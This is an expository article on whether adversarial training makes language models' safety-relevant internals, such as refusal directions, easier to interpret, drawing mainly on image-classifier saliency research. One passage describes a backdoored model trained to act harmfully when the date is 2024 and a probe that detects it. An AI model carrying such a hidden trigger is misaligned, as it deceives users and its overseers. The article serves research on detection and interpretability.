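# Does adversarial training make a model's safety-relevant internals easier to interpret?

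## Adversarial training and what it means to interpret a model's internals

Adversarial training is a method of making a neural network harder to fool. During training, a short program, called the attacker, alters the network's inputs, or the numbers the network computes from them, to make it fail, and the network learns to behave correctly anyway. Interpretability is the study of what information a trained network holds, where it holds it, and how that information leads to an output. In the late 2010s, work on image classifiers suggested that adversarially trained networks were easier for people to understand.

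Whether the same is true of language models matters most for the internals that bear on safety, such as those that represent a request as harmful or make a chat model decline it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists jobs that safety teams hope to do by reading internals, such as detecting when a running model is lying or finding a planted backdoor before release. Besides making a model's behaviour safer, adversarial training could make these jobs easier by making the internals more readable, or harder by scrambling them. The evidence on language models is recent and thin, and some of it conflicts.

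### Training against an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as an ordinary one but that the network gets wrong. Random noise has to be very heavy to fool most image classifiers, but for virtually any image there is some tiny, well-chosen change that fools them (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*). If we picture the image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, the boundary between "cat" and "dog" is far away in most directions but very close in a few, and the attacker tries to find those few.

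The standard recipe for defence comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

> minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

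Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, choosing the one that makes the loss as large as possible without the size of δ exceeding ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. The training algorithm then searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss small. If it succeeds completely, no change within the budget can make the network misclassify an input it was trained on.

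Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the recipe approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps:

> next x = Π( current x + α · sign of the gradient of L with respect to x )

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction, and the projection Π pulls back any pixel that has moved beyond the budget, the maximum change allowed from its original value. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, with seven steps of size 2. For a pixel whose original value is 100, the attack starts from a random value between 92 and 108, say 105. If the gradient is positive, the pixel moves to 107. If it is positive again, the step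 would take the pixel to 109, so the projection sets it back to 108. After seven steps on all the pixels at once, the network takes one ordinary training step on the altered image with its original, correct label. The attack then starts afresh on the next batch, using the updated network.

Danskin's theorem guarantees that a weight update computed at the attacked image also improves the worst case if the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss fell steadily in practice. The quality of the attack matters more than these conditions. Networks trained against a large one-step attack learned to handle that attack's narrow set of examples but had no resistance to PGD, so the reliability of a claim that a model is "robust" depends on the attack used to support it.

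Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a wide network reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.8% on images altered by a 20-step attack. Small networks could not learn the robust task, and some predicted the same class for every image. They argue that a boundary that keeps its distance from every training image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images. Since nothing in the training objective rewards legibility, one might expect a more complicated boundary to make the internals harder to read.

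Text needs a different kind of attack because a word can't be changed by a small amount. The attack can instead perturb the vectors that represent words inside the model (embedding-space adversarial training) or the vectors that a hidden layer produces (latent adversarial training, or LAT). The min-max objective stays the same, but ε now limits how far a vector may move. Below, a "robust model" is one trained with any of these kinds of adversarial training, and a "standard model" is its matched counterpart trained without them.

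### What there is to read inside a model

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. In a transformer, the design behind today's chat models, every word or word fragment has such a list at every layer, and the layers communicate by addition. Each layer reads the current list, computes something from it, and adds the result back in:

> activations after a layer = activations before it + output of its attention heads + output of its MLP

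Attention heads mostly move information between positions in the text, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which most of the methods in the later sections read from or write to. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can examine how much any one component contributed.

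A list of, say, 768 activations is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space. A feature is a property of the input that the model uses in its computation, such as "this text is in French". The usual working assumption is that each feature has its own direction, and that the further the activations extend along it, the more strongly the property is present. Single neurons are poor units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Barez and colleagues treat the assumption that features are directions as an approximation that works for some concepts and fails for others. They call something a feature only if it predicts the concept and changing it changes the model's behaviour in the matching way.

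The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and that two harmful requests gave the points (3, 1) and (5, 3) while two harmless ones gave (1, 2) and (1, 0). The harmful average is (4, 2), the harmless average is (1, 1), and the difference of means is (3, 1). A point's score is found by multiplying each of its coordinates by the matching coordinate of this vector and adding the results. The harmful points score 10 and 18, and the harmless ones 5 and 3, so any threshold between 5 and 10 separates the groups. Directional ablation subtracts from every point its component along (3, 1), which moves both group averages to (−0.2, 0.6). This erases the average difference between the groups, and a researcher can then let the model continue from the altered activations and observe what it does. Researchers find the refusal direction, which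 comes up repeatedly in later sections, by subtracting averages in this way.

A linear probe does a similar job with a trained classifier. It takes activations with known labels and learns a weight for each coordinate so that the weighted sum predicts the label. A good score means that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. Activations can contain information that no later layer uses, and the probe may have learned something that only correlates with the label. Barez and colleagues recommend two checks. The first is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, the original score reflected the probe's own flexibility. The second is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This check is less informative when behaviour stays the same, because the model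 may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Probe results usually come as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example above, all four harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. Add a third harmless request at (4, 1). It scores 13, above one harmful request and below the other, so five of the six pairs are now in order and the AUROC falls to about 0.83. The AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a given threshold would raise. High values can also mislead. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a model with a planted backdoor, which made it behave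 harmlessly when the date was 2023 and harmfully when it was 2024. A difference of means, taken from pairs such as a question about doing something dangerous followed by "yes" or by "no", detected the backdoored behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of activation lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The detector worked very well as an alarm, but that gave little reason to think that its direction was the model's representation of danger.

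Unlike probes, which find only what someone thought to label, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to list a model's features without labels. It is a small network whose encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and whose decoder D adds up the matching directions to rebuild h. In the classic version, training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. These features are often much easier to name than single neurons, but the method has known faults. Two training runs can produce different features, a specific feature can absorb part of a general one, and an accurate reconstruction of the activations need not follow the steps by which the model computed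 them. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that the set of active features can change substantially when an attacker alters the text. Some of that change may come from the underlying model, which can also behave differently on an attacked input. According to the paper, only a robust model should be expected to keep its dominant features under attack, which is one of the more concrete reasons to hope that adversarial training would help.

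### Senses of "easier to interpret"

With these tools, "easier to interpret" can mean several measurable things, and each experiment in later sections tests one or two of them.

- People can recognise what a gradient or a unit responds to. For an image classifier, the gradient with respect to the input is itself a picture, with one value per pixel, and researchers can ask whether it looks like anything.
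- Fewer features need inspecting. One counts the SAE features that are active on a task, or the number that together account for most of the model's answer.
- Circuits are smaller. A circuit is the part of a network's connections that is enough to reproduce one behaviour, and its faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that it reproduces by itself. The size of a circuit means little without the faithfulness at which someone measured it; Barez and colleagues put the typical circuit at 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.
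- A concept sits in one stable direction. Different prompts then yield nearly the same vector, and removing that vector removes the behaviour.
- A probe keeps working on new data: on other topics, on attacked prompts, or on the same model after more training.

A model can be simpler by one measure but not by another. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found that a robust version of a small language model used fewer features on a task than the standard version, but its circuit was smaller only when it had to meet a high faithfulness threshold. Robustness could also make a model harder to interpret. If a model's refusals depended on many directions, an attacker could no longer disable them by deleting a single direction, but monitoring one would no longer be enough for an auditor to track them.

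An explanation can also be clear to people without being true of the model. Barez and colleagues score explanations on five criteria, one of which is human understanding. The other four are whether the explanation identifies the parts that cause the behaviour, whether it covers all of the behaviour, whether it holds up under a change of random seed or wording, and whether the parts it identifies are necessary and sufficient. They complain that the field tends to reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones. This criticism applies fairly strongly here, since much of the early enthusiasm about robust image models was based on pictures that looked right.

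### How alignment researchers took up the question

The idea that adversarial training might make interpretability easier was circulating among alignment researchers by December 2021. A reader suggested it in a comment on Beth Barnes's post *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful*, reasoning that adversarial training removes some of the fragile features and that pictures of the remaining ones tend to be clearer. The reader gave examples only from vision and wondered whether anything similar happened in language models.

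Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT who worked on both subjects, made the claim much more strongly in 2023, in the ninth part of his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He called the two fields "inseparable" and said that robust networks are more interpretable and vice versa. As evidence that interpretable networks are more robust, he cited papers in which networks trained to have cleaner saliency maps (pictures of which input pixels mattered) became harder to attack. His main evidence that robust networks are more interpretable was a 2019 paper by Engstrom and colleagues, in which adversarial training made it much easier to produce pictures of a network's internal features that people could describe. Casper noted that the paper did not use those pictures for any engineering task. He also mentioned a few techniques, including lateral inhibition, that seem to improve both robustness and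 interpretability.

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, accepted that robust models tend to have more interpretable gradients, but thought it still unclear whether models with more interpretable gradients also tend to be more robust. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote that the readability of robust models still needed confirming, and that much research already relied on it.

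Casper was less sure why the link exists and offered two explanations. The first is that attacks exploit real features, patterns that do predict the label but that people can't see, and that the features that make a network fragile are mostly the same ones that make it hard to understand. The second is that attacks exploit accidental flaws, and adversarial training is one regulariser among many, a constraint that keeps a network simple and happens to improve both robustness and readability. The link between robustness and interpretability fits both explanations, and he marked it "inconclusive" as evidence for either. If the regulariser explanation is right, a constraint that takes less compute might make networks just as readable without the attacks. If the hidden-feature explanation is right, the readability comes from training against the attacks, and the network loses accuracy because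 it gives up useful patterns.

A 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues led Casper to favour the hidden-features explanation. They altered images so that a network mistook them for another class, labelled them with that wrong class, and trained a new network on these images. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, but the new network still did surprisingly well on ordinary images, so the invisible alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

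Commenters on the post most strongly challenged Casper's treatment of superposition. Superposition offers a third explanation, in which features that share dimensions interfere with one another and attackers exploit the interference. Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that small models which packed in more features were easier to attack. Casper objected that this was only a correlation, and that their measure of packing was faulty because in many networks scaling up the weights can inflate it without changing any classifications. A commenter answered that these models were autoencoders that used the same weights to encode and decode, so rescaling them would change the loss, and that a second measure in the paper, unaffected by scaling, broadly agreed with the first. Casper conceded that he had missed the shared weights. Another commenter responded to the objection about correlation by arguing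 that in a toy model without superposition, changing one input affects only the matching output, so this kind of vulnerability appears only once features overlap. That seems right for such toy models, but it is unclear how much of a large network's fragility has the same cause.

Casper's strongest argument against superposition came from Huang and colleagues (2022), who found deep, narrow networks more robust than shallow, wide ones of equal size and performance. He reasoned that narrow layers must pack their information more densely, so if packing caused fragility, the narrow networks should have done worse. A commenter saw no reason to expect more superposition in a narrow network with the same features and the same total number of neurons, and asked how hidden features would explain the result any better. Casper replied that a thin layer holding a given amount of information must hold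 more of it per neuron. That is true, but information per neuron is not the same as overlap between features. He did not answer the question about hidden features, or another reader's request to say what he meant by "regularizers". The commenters argued at least as well as Casper, and superposition remained a plausible explanation. Bereska's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, a later research proposal, applied the idea that interpretability and adversarial robustness research help each other to mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations.

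Casper argued that if standard networks rely partly on patterns people can't perceive, human-led interpretability can't fully explain them in intuitive terms. It would then make more sense, he thought, to train networks that rely less on such patterns. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP in 2023, doubted that this followed. A mathematical pattern can look random until someone proves a theorem that explains it in familiar terms, and an odd-looking feature might have a similar explanation. Casper agreed that it might, if researchers changed the basic vocabulary they use to describe what a network is doing. In the post, he had limited his conclusion to vision, where nearly all the evidence was.

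## Why robust image classifiers have readable input gradients

Much of the evidence from vision concerns the input gradient, which is the same gradient that PGD uses. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. If the rate is 0.5, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. A saliency map is this gradient drawn as an image.

Researchers take the input gradient of either the loss or the score for one class. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, expected most findings about one gradient to hold for the other, since the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the score gradients. A map of the loss gradient shows which way an attacker would push each pixel.

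### Edges in place of noise

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the loss gradients of standard and robust networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 photographs and a reduced version of ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. They only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest for display. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' followed edges and other parts of the object that people notice.

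Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with a much larger budget than the one used in training. The resulting image looked like a noisy copy of the original when the network was standard, but often like a picture of another class when it was robust. They called these experiments exploratory, but others soon saw similar gradients in other kinds of network. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) reports them for networks that label every pixel of an image, and *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) for networks that learn image representations from a mutual-information objective.

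Tsipras and colleagues' explanation is that small pixel changes don't alter what a person sees, so a network that has learned to ignore them should rely on more of the same features as a person. They also built a simple data model to explain why robust networks lose accuracy, and it may also explain why their gradients differ from those of standard networks.

Each input in the model has a label of +1 or −1 and, in this example, 901 features. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other 900 are very weak. Each is 0.1 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label only about 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√900, or about 0.033, while the mean stays at 0.1 times the label. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the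 right sign about 99.9% of the time. If only accuracy matters, the average predicts the label better than the first feature.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.2 can shift them all by that amount towards the wrong label. The weak features then have a mean of −0.1 times the label, and their average gives the right label only about 0.1% of the time. When the first feature is right, the attack moves it from 1 to 0.8, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is still right 95% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off applies to every classifier on this data. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

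For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the list of weights. The classifier that averages the weak features has 900 small, equal weights, which would look like an even haze if drawn as a picture. The robust classifier has one large weight, which would look like a single bright spot. Tsipras and colleagues found something similar in linear classifiers that separated handwritten 5s from 7s: the standard one gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored them. This explains why a robust gradient would be concentrated on fewer pixels, but it explains why people should recognise those pixels only if we also assume that people see the strong features and miss the weak ones.

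### How an attacker removes weak features

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out how training gets rid of the small weights in a network with one layer. The attacker moves each feature by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score for the right label by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

> loss under attack = g( ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …) − y · (w·x) )

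Here w is the list of weights, y is the label and g is an increasing function, such as the logistic loss. Each unit of weight adds a penalty of ε and a benefit equal to the feature's strength a, which is the average of the feature times the label. If the weight already has the right sign, its expected growth in one training step is at most a positive number times (a − ε). In the example above, ε is 0.2 and a weak feature has a strength of 0.1, so a − ε is −0.1 and its weight shrinks towards zero. The first feature has a strength of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so a − ε is 0.7 and its weight can grow.

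The proof doesn't cover deep networks, so Chalasani and colleagues tested those experimentally. They used integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank baseline image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by how much that pixel changed. They used the Gini index to measure how concentrated the resulting map was. The index is 0 when all pixels matter equally and approaches 1 when a few matter and the rest don't. For comparison, they trained other models without adversarial training but with a standard L1 penalty, which pushes weights toward zero by adding the sum of their absolute values to the loss.

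| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, L1 penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

The last two datasets are tables of numbers, and their models had one layer. In those models, the L1 penalty concentrated the maps about as much as adversarial training did, as the theory would suggest. In the deep image networks, adversarial training concentrated them roughly four to fifteen times as much as the L1 penalty. The comparison is imperfect because the L1 models lost less accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 adversarial training gave both more concentrated maps and better accuracy. The concentration in deep networks therefore probably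 doesn't come just from pushing weights to zero.

### Geometric explanations

A concentrated gradient could still look like nothing in particular. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, gave a reason why it should resemble the image. Take a linear classifier that decides between two classes by the sign of w·x. The smallest change that flips its decision is the distance from x to the boundary:

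> distance = |w·x| / ‖w‖

They defined the alignment between an image and its saliency map by the same formula, with the gradient in place of w. The gradient of a linear score is w, so the two quantities are equal, and a robust linear classifier must have a gradient that resembles its inputs.

For example, let x = (3, 4) be an image of two pixels. If w = (3, 4), the distance is |9 + 16| / 5 = 5, which is the length of x and the largest value possible, and the gradient equals the image. If w = (−3, 4), the distance is |−9 + 16| / 5 = 1.4, and the gradient matches the image except that the sign of the first pixel is flipped.

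The equality fails when the score includes a constant b. The distance becomes |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, but the alignment doesn't change. With w = (−3, 4) and b = 18, the distance is (7 + 18) / 5 = 5, while the alignment is still 1.4. Deep networks contain many such constants, called biases. They also have many classes, and the nearest boundary depends on the difference between two class scores, while a saliency map usually shows the gradient of one. Finally, the gradient may change between the image and the boundary.

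Etmann and colleagues tested how well the relation holds in real networks. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned several on ImageNet, penalizing the size of the gradient to make some more robust than others. They then attacked 1,000 images per network. On ImageNet, the networks with a larger median distance to the boundary also had a higher median alignment. Within any one ImageNet network, however, an image's distance had no visible correlation with its alignment. On MNIST the two were closely correlated from image to image, but the median alignment levelled off in the most robust networks. The linear formula therefore seems to describe a tendency across networks, and we can't use it to predict which saliency maps from a given network will be clear. Alignment is also a crude measure of readability. A gradient that copied the whole photograph, background included, would get a perfect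 score but reveal nothing about what the classifier used.

Most possible grids of pixels look like static, and natural images are thought to lie near a thin, curved surface in the space of all grids, called the image manifold. Kim and colleagues reasoned that if a step along the loss gradient stays near this surface, the change should look like part of an image. To test whether this happens with robust networks, they trained a generative network on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to compress images and rebuild them. Because each generative network had learned only from natural images, they used the distance between a picture and its rebuilt version to estimate the picture's distance from the manifold. On all three datasets, adversarial examples made against robust networks were closer to the manifold than those made against standard ones, and stronger attacks during training brought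 them closer still.

Kim and colleagues conjecture that standard networks have less readable gradients because their decision boundaries are tilted. Suppose that two classes differ along one direction, and that all the images have nearly the same value along a second. The images hardly constrain how the boundary leans in the second direction, so it can lean until it passes close to all of them. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so it then points away from the natural images. Adversarial training straightens the boundary by penalising it for passing so close to the images. Kim and colleagues saw this in a two-dimensional toy problem, where a stronger attacker removed more of the tilt, but they left a proper test on images for later work.

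Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) made this idea exact in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. The gradient at any image splits into a part that runs along the manifold and a part that points off it. If these parts have lengths 3 and 1, the gradient's squared length is 9 + 1 = 10, and the off-manifold part makes up 10% of it. When a little random noise is added to the image, the off-manifold part of the noise also causes 10% of the average squared change in the output. They proved that these two fractions are always equal when the noise is small, so a gradient lies along the manifold exactly when the classifier is less sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it.

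This leaves open why robust training would flatten a classifier more in some directions than in others, since an attacker may perturb an image in any direction. They answer that the training images all lie on the manifold, and the classifier has to change along it to tell the classes apart. Flattening the classifier along the manifold makes it less accurate, but flattening it off the manifold doesn't. They argue for this informally, without a proof.

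They trained networks on CIFAR-10 to many levels of robustness, using several methods, including PGD adversarial training, a penalty on the gradient, and training with random noise. To measure readability without human judges, they compared each network's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would move the picture to make it more natural. As robustness increased from zero, sensitivity off the manifold fell, sensitivity along it stayed about the same, and the gradients became more like the diffusion model's. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less natural again, so the most readable gradients came from networks with intermediate robustness.

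Srinivas and colleagues also proposed a stronger hypothesis, that people can read a gradient if and only if it lies along the part of the image that depends on the label. The data model of Tsipras and colleagues is a problem for this hypothesis. All 900 weak features depend on the label and the most accurate classifier uses them, so its gradient meets the condition but still looks like haze. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that if the whole image depends on the label, even an ideal classifier's gradient would highlight all of it.

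### Can a network have one without the other?

Readable gradients may not require strong robustness. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with perturbation budgets from 1 to 8 on the 255-point brightness scale. The gradients of the network trained with a budget of 1 appeared to match the images well, though Aggarwal and colleagues judged this only by eye. That network was as accurate as the standard one on unaltered images (90.95% against 90.88%). Under a PGD attack with a budget of 8, its accuracy was only 4.5%, compared with 47.4% for the network trained at that budget. It did have some robustness, since it got 34% right under an attack with a budget of 4, where the standard network got almost nothing right.

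They also took a measurement that didn't depend on anyone's impression of a gradient. They used a different kind of saliency map to draw a box around the bird in each photograph from a dataset of bird species, then counted how often the box overlapped well enough with the true one. It did so in 60% of the photographs for the standard network, and in 78%, 75% and 70% for the robust networks as the training budget increased. Together with the peak that Srinivas and colleagues found, this suggests that a little adversarial training brings much of the benefit and that more can reduce it.

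Noack and colleagues tested the reverse direction by training networks to have readable gradients and then attacking them. They added two terms to the ordinary loss:

> loss = classification loss − λ₁ · cos(gradient, target map) + λ₂ · ‖gradient‖

The first new term rewards a gradient that points the same way as a given target map, and the second keeps the gradient small. The target maps came from an adversarially trained network. Noack and colleagues smoothed them by averaging the gradient over 50 noisy copies of each image, then set small values to zero. Because a small gradient gives some protection by itself, they also trained control networks, some on target maps with shuffled pixels and others on maps from a standard network.

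On CIFAR-10, under an attack with a budget of 8, the standard network classified 0.01% of images correctly. Training on shuffled maps raised this to 1.9%, and penalising the gradients of all the class scores, with no target map, raised it to 2.5%. Training on the robust network's maps raised it to 14.3%. Adversarial training did better still, reaching 25.4% and keeping more accuracy on unaltered images. The pattern on MNIST was similar.

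The pattern in the target maps clearly matters, since shuffling it removed most of the gain, but it is less clear that readability is the reason. Smoothed maps from a standard network are also easier to read than raw gradients, yet they gave only 1.8% on CIFAR-10, no better than shuffled maps. The maps that worked came from a robust network and may have transferred some of its robustness in a form that has little to do with whether people can read them. Noack and colleagues argue against this because smoothing the robust network's maps helped further, from 8.2% to 14.3%. That is some evidence for their view, but smoothing might also have made the maps better at transferring the robust network's behaviour. Srinivas and colleagues cite later work by Ganz and colleagues (2023) that also made networks more robust by training them towards readable gradients.

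Nearly all of these studies relied on researchers' own inspection or on automatic measures. An exception is *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which reports a pilot study with 11 people. The study compared standard networks, networks trained with a gradient penalty, and networks trained with a defence called distillation. Each participant saw 30 digits that an attack had altered until the network misclassified them as a chosen target digit, and named the two most plausible labels for each.

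For MNIST, participants chose the attack's target label as the most plausible for 16.4% of the images that fooled the gradient-penalised network and 2.0% of those that fooled the standard one. They found the mistake reasonable for 41.8% of the gradient-penalised network's images and 26.0% of the standard network's. For street-view house numbers, these figures were 81.5% and 63.3%. The differences in reasonable mistakes had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, which is unsurprising with so few participants. The study supports the link between robustness and readable gradients only indirectly, because participants rated altered images rather than saliency maps and saw no images from adversarially trained networks.

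Ross and Doshi-Velez also looked at the gradients of adversarially trained networks and thought them only slightly more readable than those of standard networks, and much less readable than those of gradient-penalised networks. This conflicts with what Tsipras and colleagues reported a year later. The kind of attack used in training may explain the difference. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained against an attack that takes a single large step, and Mądry and colleagues had found that such training gives no resistance to PGD.

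Casper gives two explanations of the link between robustness and interpretability, one based on regularisation and the other on hidden features. Etmann and colleagues, Srinivas and colleagues, and Ross and Doshi-Velez all obtained clearer gradients by penalising the gradient during training, without using adversarial examples. We would expect this if adversarial training were one regulariser among several. But a gradient penalty also discourages a network from using many weak patterns, so the result doesn't rule out the explanation based on hidden features. The penalty was also faster than adversarial training in Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, where it made training about twice as slow, compared with three times for adversarial training.

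### Whether the maps are true

A clear saliency map can misrepresent how the classifier works. Kim and colleagues point to guided backpropagation, a method that produces sharp maps by modifying the gradient as it passes back through the network. Nie and colleagues showed in 2018 that this method partly reconstructs the input image, regardless of the network's output. Raw gradients from a robust network don't have this fault, but their clarity is no evidence that they are accurate.

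A more direct test is to delete pixels. Kim and colleagues ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by gradient and replaced the highest-ranked ones with a constant value. They then trained a new network on the altered images, because a network that has never seen images with missing pixels may fail on them for that reason alone. They measured how far the new network's accuracy fell compared with deleting pixels at random, and repeated the test with the lowest-ranked pixels deleted instead. With one exception among the combinations they tried, gradients from networks trained against stronger attacks ranked the pixels better. The accuracy of the networks that supplied the gradients fell almost steadily on unaltered images as the ranking improved.

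Shah, Jain and Netrapalli's *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) used a sharper version of this test, called DiffROAR. They trained one new network on images that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another on images that kept only the same number of bottom-ranked pixels. The score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's, and a random ranking scores zero on average. For standard ResNets, a common type of image network, the score was negative on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever they kept less than 40% of the pixels. In those cases, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for telling the classes apart than those with the largest. Robust ResNets had positive scores, and larger budgets raised them on all four datasets tested. This fits the results of Kim and colleagues but seems to conflict with the peak that Srinivas and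 colleagues found. However, ranking accuracy and natural appearance are different measures, and the budgets may have been too small to reach the decline.

Nobody knows for certain which pixels a network uses in a real photograph, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, where this was known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a meaningless square pattern. The digit is on top in half of the images. Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of images correctly, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction, so both were using the digit. The robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit, while the standard networks' gradients also highlighted the pattern.

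Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, their term for when the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. When they always put the digit on top, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit too. In a simplified version with ten positions, where the informative value could appear in any of the first five, a standard network's gradient was equally large at all five, while a robust network's gradient highlighted only the position that mattered for that input. They proved that the equal spread can arise in very wide standard networks with one hidden layer.

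This result complicates Tsipras and colleagues' explanation. In their data model, a standard classifier has a messy gradient because it relies on hundreds of weak features. In BlockMNIST, the standard network has a messy gradient even though it relies on the digit, just as the robust one does. The gradient correctly reflects the score's sensitivity to small changes in the other block, where a digit might have been, but that sensitivity is a poor guide to why the network classified this image as it did. So when adversarial training makes a saliency map cleaner, we can't conclude that the network has switched to features that are easier to understand, because it may have used the same features before, when its gradient showed them less clearly.

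The experiments above date from 2017 to 2023, and none of them used a language model. The image classifiers were convolutional or fully connected networks, not transformers. Much of the evidence also depends on people being able to view the gradient as a picture, which they can't do with a language model, where the input gradient is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each word fragment. A researcher could still rank the word fragments by the magnitude of their vectors and run a test like DiffROAR on a standard and a robust language model.

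## Whether people understand the learned features of robust image models better

A saliency map shows which pixels a network's output is sensitive to, but not which features the network has learned to detect. Adversarial training could replace features that people can't see with ones they can, or it could make features easier to visualize but about as hard to understand as before. Researchers initially argued for the first possibility, mostly based on visualizations. The results of the largest test with human participants, from 2023, fit the second better.

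### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, treat a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry something looks. They rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, two quantities then matter:

> usefulness of f = the average of y · f(x)
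>
> usefulness under attack = the average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) that any allowed δ can produce

A feature is useful if the first quantity is positive. A useful feature is robust if the second quantity is also positive, and non-robust if the attacker can push the second quantity below zero. In the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, the first feature is robust and the 900 weak features are useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards both kinds because it scores features only on how well they predict the label.

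To find out whether real image datasets contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the relabelling experiment that later persuaded Casper. It has five steps:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose a new class for it, say "cat".
2. Find a tiny change that makes a standard network classify the image as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat", and treat the rest of the training set in the same way.
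4. Train a new network on these images with ordinary training.
5. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They chose the new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as changing every dog to a cat. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
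| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

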